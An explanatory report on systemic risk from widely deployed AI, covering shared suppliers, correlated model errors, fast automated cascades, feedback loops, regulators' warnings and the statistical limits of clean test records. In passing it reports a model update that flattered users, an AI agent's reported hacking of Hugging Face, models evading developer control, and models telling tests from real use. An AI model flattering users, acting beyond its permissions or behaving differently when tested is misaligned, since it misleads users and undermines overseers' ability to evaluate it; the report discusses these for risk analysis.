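# Systemic risk from AI deployment under deep uncertainty: why estimates are weak and safeguards have limits

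## What are systemic risk and deep uncertainty?

Systemic risk from AI deployment is the risk that a fault in an AI system, or misuse of one, harms people and organisations far from where it occurred. Concern about this risk has grown with the number of users. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a paper by scientific advisers to the EU body that monitors financial stability, states that 13% of EU firms outside finance reported some use of AI in 2024, up from 8% in 2023. It adds that thousands of companies use models that go back to a very small number of providers. A flaw in one such model can therefore affect many organisations at once.

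People disagree widely about how likely such a failure is and how bad it would be. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but some arises because "systemic", "risk", "uncertain" and "catastrophic" each have more than one meaning in the literature.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Economists and bank regulators were the first to use the term "systemic risk", and they used it loosely. In *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta attributed this to the term's origin in policy debates, where nobody had needed a precise definition. It also noted that people often confuse the term with "systematic risk", the part of an investment's risk that follows the whole market and that an investor cannot remove by holding many different assets.

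After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments wanted a firmer definition of systemic risk. In *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) defined it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that starts with damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy, meaning the production and sale of ordinary goods and services. Under this definition, a share price crash that makes investors poorer is not a systemic event unless it also interrupts a service such as lending. The definition also rests on what economists call negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. When a bank weighs its own gains and losses,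 it has little reason to count the losses that its failure would cause elsewhere.

IMF, BIS and FSB staff judged how much an institution matters by its size, whether others could quickly provide the same service, and its links with the rest of the system. They declined to draw a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic institutions because a firm that could fail almost unnoticed in a good year may set off a panic if it fails in a bad one.

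Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" differently. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are those that result from "widespread deployment" across society and the economy. Their two examples are disruption of the labour market and the erosion of people's ability to make their own informed choices. Both can happen without anything malfunctioning. If millions of people check a chatbot's answers a little less carefully each year, the combined effect may be large even though no single failure sets off the next.

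The EU's AI Act gives the term a third meaning, which carries legal duties. Under point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because they affect such things as public health, security and fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer through the firms that build on it to the final users. Under point 64, capabilities are high-impact if they at least match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

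The requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models has drawn the sharpest criticism. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that decades of research on finance located systemic risk in the interaction between components, whereas the Act defines it by the properties of one component. They argue that the definition can miss a modest model deep inside critical infrastructure yet cover a huge model that hardly anyone has integrated. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act turns the uncertainty about these models into a flexible legal category without reducing it. Still, the Act's approach has some merit, because a regulator can find out how much computing went into a model before its release, when nobody yet knows how many banks will use it.

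A risk can be systemic under one of these definitions and not under another. A small fraud detector that every bank in a country relies on is a systemic risk in the financial sense but probably not in the Act's, since its capabilities are far below the frontier. A frontier model that helps one group build a biological weapon could qualify under the Act for its effect on public security, but Bengio and colleagues classify that danger as malicious use rather than systemic risk.

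In this report, "systemic risk" means the risk that harm spreads from where it starts through a connected system, in which the wide deployment of AI creates many of the connections. This definition combines the financial meaning with that of the *International AI Safety Report*. The cause can be a bug, an attack or a habit that millions of users share. The term has its legal meaning only in discussions of the AI Act.

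### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Article 3 of the AI Act also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This is the usual definition, but it leaves open what determines the severity. Researchers who study natural disasters break risk down into hazard (the event or condition that can do damage), exposure (the people and things in its path) and vulnerability (how badly they suffer if it reaches them). A strong earthquake under an empty desert, for example, is a large hazard but poses almost no risk, because there is almost nothing exposed to it.

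Suppose forty banks rent the same AI model from one vendor to screen payments. The model scores each payment for likely fraud before the money leaves the bank, and holds any payment that scores above a cut-off until a member of staff has checked it. One night the vendor installs a retrained version. The hazard is that this version gives high scores to salary payments, because hundreds of similar transfers leaving one account within a minute resemble a known pattern of theft.

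The exposure consists of the forty banks, the employers who pay through them and the workers who expect their wages. If the vendor had sent the update to two banks first, the flaw would have been the same, but the exposure would have been a twentieth as large, assuming the banks are of similar size. Vulnerability varies among both banks and workers. A bank that kept the old version ready can switch back within the hour, while a bank that dismissed its reviewers when it bought the model now has a hundred thousand held payments and nobody to review them. A late salary is a nuisance to workers with savings, but it can make those without savings miss a rent payment.

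Definitions of vulnerability also vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a survey in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds and could revise them after reading one another's reasons. It treats exposure as part of vulnerability and calls the other part "sensitivity". Separating exposure from sensitivity is useful because different people control them. The vendor decides how many banks get an update on the same night, and each bank decides whether to keep a fallback.

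The example also shows why an average can hide a systemic risk. Suppose each model has a 1% chance per year of a bad update. If the forty banks used forty independent models, there would be about a 33% chance that at least one bank had a bad update in a given year, and almost no chance that all forty did. With one shared model, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that every bank is in trouble on the same day. The expected number of affected banks is 0.4 a year in both arrangements, but customers of a single troubled bank can turn to the other thirty-nine, which they can't do if all forty are in trouble. Two banks can share a model without ever having lent to each other, and Cecchetti and colleagues observe that traditional stress tests, which follow the debts that banks owe one another, do not capture this kind of link well.

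### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown outcomes

The 1% in that calculation was made up. Economists have long distinguished several states of knowledge, and which one applies determines whether anyone could replace the 1% with a real figure.

Sometimes people know the probabilities or can measure them. For example, the vendor can measure how often the model raises false alarms on ordinary days, because it has records of millions of past payments and knows which turned out to be fraudulent. That rate will hold as long as new payments resemble past ones.

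Sometimes people can list what might happen but have no basis for assigning odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight called this "uncertainty" and kept "risk" for cases where the odds can be measured. Much of what is called systemic risk is uncertainty in Knight's sense. For example, anyone can describe a faulty update to an AI model that stops wage payments at forty banks on a payday. But this has not happened often enough for anyone to estimate its frequency, and the model, the vendor and the banks' procedures will all have changed before it has.

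Some outcomes cannot be listed in advance. Engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 could have listed dangers such as fire and poisoning, but not damage to the ozone layer, which chemists first proposed in 1974. Cecchetti and colleagues describe something similar when they write of "unknown (and unknowable)" risks that AI poses to society at large. Nobody can give a current example, because any danger we can name can be listed. Safeguards can at least target the listed dangers in Knight's case, but unlisted dangers call for general precautions such as spare capacity and the ability to switch a system off.

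Many statisticians would object to Knight's distinction. Leonard Savage argued in the 1950s that a probability is a degree of belief, and that a person who has to choose between bets always has one, whether or not any frequency exists. Savage is right that an expert can always give a number, but a second expert may give one a hundred times smaller, with no data to show which of them is wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's probabilities as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

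Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave the standard definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND Corporation study of long-term policy. They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes how the parts of the system interact, which probability distributions to use for the important unknowns in the model, or how to value the possible outcomes.

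All three disagreements can arise over the payment screener. Economists may disagree about the model, such as whether a day of frozen wages would pass without lasting harm or start a run on the banks. The vendor and the regulator may disagree about the probability of a bad update. And a bank that bears the cost of fraud will weigh a stolen payment against a wrongly frozen account differently from the customer whose account it froze. More data might settle the disagreement about probability and perhaps the one about the model, but it would not settle the last. A group can also agree on everything that might happen and still be deeply uncertain, because its members cannot agree on how those outcomes come about or how much they matter.

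### How much harm is "catastrophic"?

A risk estimate needs an event to assign a probability to. For the worst outcomes, that event is usually a "catastrophe", meaning harm above some stated threshold, but the thresholds vary widely.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, sets one of the lowest thresholds. AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly committee's analysis, set the figure at 100 people. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm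 on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Their thresholds for numbers of people and financial loss are 20,000 times and 100 times California's figures. They say forecasters in some tournaments gave far lower probabilities than their panel partly because those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

A higher threshold must lower the probability, even for someone whose beliefs have not changed at all. Every event that kills more than a million people also kills more than fifty. So if a person puts the chance of more than a million deaths at 2%, that same person's chance of more than fifty deaths, over the same period and from the same causes, has to be 2% or higher. How much higher is the difficulty. Suppose, as often holds roughly for wars and natural disasters, that the chance of more than x deaths falls off as a power of x:

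P(deaths > x) = C · x^(−a)

Here C is a constant and a describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Going from 50 deaths to 1 million divides the probability by 20,000^a. If the chance of more than 50 deaths is 10%, the chance of more than a million is 0.0005% when a is 1, about 0.07% when a is 0.5, and about 0.8% when a is 0.25. These answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate a. Without a value for a, an estimate for one threshold cannot be converted into an estimate for another.

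The thresholds differ in what they count as well as in size. SB 53 counts serious injuries, and it covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The frozen wages at the forty banks would not qualify even if they cost $2 billion. The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues judged whole categories of risk over a five-year period, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident.

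Even within one definition, the thresholds for financial damage and for deaths may not be equally severe. California's two figures equate to $20 million per person killed or injured, fairly close to the value of a little over $10 million that the US Department of Transportation has placed on preventing one death. The Delphi survey's figures equate to only $100,000 per death, so by the department's valuation its financial threshold is about a hundred times lower than its threshold for deaths. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 did about $125 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, which meets the survey's financial threshold for a catastrophe but falls far short of its threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they answered. For example, one expert who answered 10%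 could have been thinking of a very expensive cyberattack, while another who gave the same answer could have been thinking of a million deaths.

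## How can a failure in widely deployed AI spread?

A failure in an AI system can spread by four main routes. Many organisations may depend on the same model or supplier. Models from different suppliers may make the same mistakes. Automated systems may pass a fault along faster than people can respond. Systems that react to one another may turn a small disturbance into a large one. Ordinary software has already caused large losses through shared suppliers, fast-moving faults and feedback loops. There is much less evidence for AI. Researchers have measured shared mistakes in tests, but so far people have only modelled or imagined a large cascade that starts in an AI system.

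### Dependence on one supplier

An average can hide the danger of a joint failure, as with the forty banks that shared a payment screener. A larger group shows how much even partial sharing matters. Suppose 100 institutions each have a 1% chance per year of a given AI failure, so that the average is one failure a year. If their systems are independent, most years bring none, one or two failures, and more than five occur in only about one year in 2,000. The chance that all 100 fail in the same year is 0.01^100, or 1 in 10^200, which is effectively zero.

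Suppose 100 users of AI each have a 1% chance of a failure in any year. The expected number of failures is one a year, whether they use separate models or share one. But if they all use one model that fails for everyone at once, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 will have a failure together.

Real arrangements fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe them with a "beta factor", the fraction of each component's failures that come from a cause common to all the components. The table also includes a case where this fraction is 10%.

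| Failures with a common cause | Expected failures per year | Chance of a year with none | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent systems) | 1 | 37% | 1 in 10^200 |
| 10% | 1 | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% (one shared model) | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

Even a little dependence between institutions makes a joint failure much more likely. If they remove 90% of their common causes of failure, the chance of a joint failure falls only tenfold and remains far higher than it would be if they were fully independent.

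The average number of failures is a poor guide to harm if, as is likely, 100 simultaneous failures are more than 100 times as bad as one. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm would be about 50 times larger with one shared model than with independent ones. Experience is also a poor guide, because a shared model with these odds has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure.

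A supplier shared by 100 institutions can spend more on testing than any one of them could, and its repairs reach all of them at once. If sharing cut each institution's yearly failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of failures would fall tenfold. But each year there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 100 fail together, so the institutions would have replaced many small failures with a rare large one. This may benefit each institution but leave the people who depend on all of them worse off.

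The best-measured recent case of shared dependence was a faulty software update, not an error by an AI model. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update for Falcon, a program that watches for attacks from deep inside the Windows operating system. CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, found that the update used 21 input fields but the code that read it supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list of inputs, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they allowed any value in the last field, so Falcon never had to look it up.

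CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Those machines were disproportionately in airlines, hospitals and banks, the kinds of organisation that buy such protection. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. That is about a twentieth of the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used as the financial threshold for a catastrophe.

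Several features of the outage carry over to AI. One supplier changed its product for thousands of organisations at once, and they had no say in the timing. Recovery lasted far longer than the fault itself. The damage was also greater than one would expect from the supplier's share of the whole market, because it depended on which organisations relied on the supplier.

A failure in a widely used AI model would differ from the Falcon outage in other ways. A faulty model can keep giving fluent, plausible answers that are wrong in one case out of fifty. These errors are harder to notice than a crashed computer, and nobody would know about them within 78 minutes. Most AI models run on the supplier's own machines, so the supplier can restore the old version for everyone without sending staff to each computer. That stops new errors but does not reverse the loans refused or accounts frozen in the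 meantime. Falcon could bring down a whole computer because of its privileged place in the operating system. A chatbot that only drafts text has no such access, but an AI agent with permission to change files and send payments comes closer.

A mild version of this failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. It later said that its tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update reached a huge number of people, but its effects were diffuse and nobody has measured the harm.

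### Different models, the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to buy from different suppliers. It works only if their models fail on different cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement that arises because both models know the right answer.

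On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option 33% of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Changing supplier made little difference to how often models agreed. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and the other features they could measure, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm than two from different companies, and about 7 points more often on the Hugging Face questions. More accurate models agreed more, even when their makers and underlying designs differed. Buyers also can't rely on brand names to tell them whether two models will make different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same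 answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers make some options tempting on purpose, and human candidates would cluster on them too. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test family behind both leaderboards, have an error of some kind. When the key is wrong, two models that both pick the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so these false ones are a larger share of their recorded errors. The general finding looks solid, since nearly every pair agreed more than chance would predict, but the rise in agreement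 among the most accurate models may partly reflect bad questions.

Later work suggests that the overlap in two models' errors depends a good deal on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had models answer each question five times and looked at all the pairings of answers in which at least one model was wrong. Across four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of these pairings. These percentages are not comparable with the 60% on Helm, because they include cases in which only one model erred. They suggest that a buyer could find two models that fail differently by measuring the overlap, and that just picking two brands might not be enough.

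Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated errors could affect job applicants. They had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. In their simulated labour market, every firm advertises the same job and interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used a single model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none.

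Random ranking is a weak baseline, because competent human recruiters would also agree that some applicants do not suit the job. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work by two of their co-authors, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, which found that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average, because a similar number get hired and those with offers have more choice. Critics of such "algorithmic monoculture" worry about the applicant whom every firm rejects because of one quirk in how models read a résumé. The evidence so far comes from a simulation built on real résumés, and nobody has measured the effect in a labour market.

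The same overlap in errors makes models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Adding a second model as a safeguard therefore provides less protection than one would expect from the two error rates.

### Faults that move faster than people

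A failure can pass along a chain of organisations even if they don't use the same model or have anything else in common. In *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook (2025) traced one such chain from the 2008 financial crisis. The default of the bank Lehman Brothers left a money market fund unable to pay its investors the full $1 per share they expected. Investors rushed to withdraw money from such funds, which then pulled back from a type of short-term debt that car-finance companies depended on. Car buyers could not get loans, sales collapsed, and unemployment in Michigan passed 14% in 2009, compared with a national peak of 10%.

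That chain took weeks and months, so officials had time to act on parts of it. Within days of Lehman's default, for example, the US Treasury had offered to guarantee money market funds. In a system with tight coupling, a term the sociologist Charles Perrow made prominent in the study of accidents, people don't have that time to act.

A software failure at the US brokerage Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows how much a delay in finding a fault can cost. Engineers had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old, disused function, which the new type of order activated, and it sent orders to the market continuously. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. While looking for the cause, staff made the problem worse by removing the new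 code from the seven servers that had it, and most of the money was gone before they understood what had happened.

The harm from a fault before anyone stops it is roughly the speed of the system multiplied by the time people take to notice and act. If that takes an hour, a clerk who misreads a rule and makes 40 payments an hour will have sent 40 wrong payments, while a program that makes ten payments a second will have sent 36,000.

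AI can tighten the coupling by taking over steps where a person used to read something before passing it on. Suppose one model reads an invoice, another checks it against an order, and a third releases the money. If the first misreads the account number, the others may treat the wrong number as a fact. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this an error cascade, in which errors in one system's output grow as other systems build on them. The invoice example shows how a cascade could work, but not how often one would get past the ordinary checks in a real firm. Knight Capital is good evidence that automation can act faster than people can respond, but weaker evidence about AI models, which may fail more gradually than a program sending runaway orders.

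### Systems that react to one another

Sometimes a failure comes entirely from the interaction between systems that each work as intended. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. He worked out that the first seller always set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, while the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule makes some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. The second perhaps had no copy and planned to buy one from the first and resell it at a profit.

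Together, the rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round:

price after n rounds = starting price × 1.268^n

Starting from $50, the book's price takes only 55 rounds to reach its peak of $23.7 million. The same formula describes feedback in general. A disturbance dies away if each round multiplies it by less than 1. If the multiplier is above 1, the disturbance grows until something outside the loop stops it. In this case, the growth seems to have stopped because one of the sellers noticed it.

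In the "flash crash" in US markets on 6 May 2010, an investment fund used a program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, according to a joint report by the SEC and the regulator of futures markets. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and passed them rapidly to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the fast traders bought and sold 27,000 contracts among themselves and others, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

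People still dispute how much the selling program was to blame, and US authorities later charged a British trader, saying his fake orders had contributed. Whatever the cause, the pause is a useful example of an automatic safeguard that worked fast enough to keep up with the problem.

Feedback between algorithms can also do harm slowly. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it, so testing the software at one station would not have revealed the problem.

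Feedback among automated systems is well documented, but mostly for systems much simpler than today's AI models. It's unclear whether newer systems will strengthen or weaken it. A model that has information about typical textbook prices might not follow a pricing rule that raises one to $23 million. But if thousands of agents have learned similar behavior, they could all sell at the same moment, each for a reason that looked sensible. Cook expects that generative AI in trading could make markets both more and less stable.

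### The financial regulators' warnings

Banks and markets combine all four routes, and their regulators have become more worried in 2026. On 31 August the FSB (2026) published a letter to G20 finance ministers from its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England. He was most immediately concerned that the most advanced models could make cyberattacks faster, larger and cheaper. Because firms share suppliers, one successful attack would become a problem for the whole system. Bailey wrote that confidence could suffer across the system "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them, or a technology they share, and to be able to rebuild their systems on empty machines.

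Bailey also warned that faster patching could cause problems if testing and recovery do not keep up. If AI helps attackers find flaws sooner, suppliers have to release patches sooner, with less time to test them. A rushed patch can take down many customers at once, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did.

This warning is partly based on events that have already happened. A Reuters report by Seers linked it to an OpenAI agent's hacking of Hugging Face that July. The systemic part is still a forecast. According to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*, companies such as Microsoft are issuing more patches, but nobody has yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Regulators also lack the data to determine how concentrated the dependence is. In an October 2025 report, the FSB listed reliance on outside suppliers and correlations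 between markets among the weaknesses that authorities find hardest to monitor.

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that heavier reliance on AI models in trading could produce herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once, CNA reported. He presented this as a possibility, not as something the Fed had observed. Similar models may synchronise trades and so amplify price swings, according to the Brazilian account in TNOnline's *Fed*. The models' shared judgement starts a price movement, which prompts further trades that enlarge it. Kim and colleagues' results lend some support to the idea that models judge alike, but they tested models on exam questions and résumés, whereas trading firms give their models private data and different goals.

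He was also concerned about bank runs. AI agents acting for ordinary customers could move deposits as soon as they spotted a better interest rate or a sign of weakness at a bank. Phones and social media have already made runs faster. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators had one night to respond, and might have only minutes if agents were moving the money, although a bank can slow withdrawals if the law allows it.

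Both men also warned about investment in AI, which is a separate risk. Bailey pointed to stretched valuations and growing leverage (investment with borrowed money). Barr said that debt at the seven largest AI firms would pass $800 billion before the end of the year and that a reversal could lead to "self-reinforcing fire sales", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'*. That could happen even if every AI model worked perfectly, because customers might pay less for AI than investors had hoped, while herding and supplier failure don't require AI firms to be in debt. News coverage often combines the two kinds of risk, and so do some statistics. In the Fed's latest survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but their reasons included cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in AI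 profits, so the figure doesn't show how many of them feared herding or shared dependence.

### Catastrophe from many smaller harms

Each of these failures has a starting point that could in principle be identified. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe, by which she means human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover, without any single decisive failure. On what she calls the "accumulative" path, smaller harms weaken institutions over the years until society collapses under a shock it would otherwise have survived. She contrasts this with the more familiar "decisive" path, in which a superintelligent system with the wrong goal overwhelms the world.

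She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, and cheap household devices have given attackers a way into important networks. Governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust official information, and governments with crises at home can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

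One objection is that societies adapt and repair themselves. They have come through plagues, depressions and world wars, and past collapses of civilisations did not end humanity. Kasirzadeh replies to the historical point that no past civilisation was as interconnected as ours, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the connections between countries that spread the virus also spread the research that produced a vaccine within a year, and the world economy grew again in 2021. Similarly, Bailey noted in his letter that frontier AI can strengthen cyber defence as well as attack.

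The disagreement depends on whether damage weakens a society's ability to repair itself. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage to a society's institutions every year, and the society repairs 20% of its total damage each year. Damage then levels off at 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 units, where yearly repair equals yearly harm. If the society would collapse at 80 units, it never reaches that point, however long the harms continue. Now suppose that, after levelling off at 50, the damage lowers the repair rate to 10%, because people trust each other less or the agencies that did the repairs have lost their staff. Damage would now level off at 100 units, and the society passes 80 in the ninth year after the repair rate falls.

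Accumulating harm therefore leads to catastrophe only if the yearly harm keeps growing or the ability to repair it falls. Kasirzadeh claims that this ability would fall because each disruption leaves the system less able to correct itself, but her evidence is the scenario, which can only show that the steps are consistent with one another. She says that the hypothesis needs validation through simulations and that researchers don't yet know how the feedback loops would interact. Several of the harms in her scenario already exist on a smaller scale, but nobody has observed them combining in the way she describes.

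Recovery times could be used to test Kasirzadeh's view. Ecologists have found that some lakes and other ecosystems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If Kasirzadeh is right, institutions that rely heavily on AI should take longer to recover from each successive outage, fraud wave or disinformation campaign of similar size. If recovery times stay level or shorten, that would suggest institutions are repairing the damage between shocks.

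## Why is the probability of an AI catastrophe so hard to estimate?

The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate partly because there is no long record of similar events. An insurer can price a car policy because thousands of similar drivers crash every year, and next year's crashes will mostly resemble last year's. Developers test AI systems before release, but the results can be misleading, and the systems keep changing afterwards. There are also possible outcomes that nobody has thought of. Even a careful estimate may rest on a mistake in the reasoning, and when the estimate is very small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the estimate itself.

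### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers run an AI system n times and see no failures. If it fails on each run with probability p, independently of the other runs, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the record counts as evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give the record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives satisfies

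(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), a bound statisticians call the rule of three. If people use the system a billion times a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day.

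| Clean tests | Highest failure rate left open | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

These figures are upper bounds. The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, and most chatbot failures do little harm. But ruling out a danger requires a low enough upper bound, and clean tests lower it slowly. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely should, after 10,000 clean runs, still give only about even odds that the next 10,000 will all be clean.

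The historical record gives a much weaker upper bound. In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no AI system has killed more than a million people, one of the thresholds that Saeri and colleagues put to their panel. If each year counts as one trial with the same probability, n is 4, which is too small for the approximation. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), so the record excludes only yearly probabilities above about 53% at 95% confidence. Even if the yearly probability were 20%, four years without such an event would have a 41% chance, so the record is only weak evidence against that estimate. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without such an event.

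Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with flight-control software, which aviation authorities wanted to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight has an average time to failure of 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

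One way around this is to find and fix bugs, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. Removing one program's first six bugs had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. But if the fitted trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

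Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging improves software reliability more and more slowly because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures less often and are harder to find. During testing of one command-and-control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the bugs caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

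This argument applies only partly to AI models, because a developer can run huge numbers of copies at once. Butler and Finelli allow for such cases, calculating that a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. But they add that someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. With AI, the judge is usually another model, which misses some failures. If it catches only a fraction s of them, the ceiling rises to 3/(s·n). If it catches one in ten, for example, the 300,000 possible failures a day become 3 million.

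All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini say any prediction from test data depends on this assumption, which is often false for AI.

### The gap between tests and use

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system does in tests before release and how it behaves in use. It arises partly because testers pick prompts that are likely to provoke failures, so the failure rate in tests can be far higher than the rate among ordinary users. The test rate can also be too low, because users think of things that testers did not. Another cause is that many models can distinguish tests from real use.

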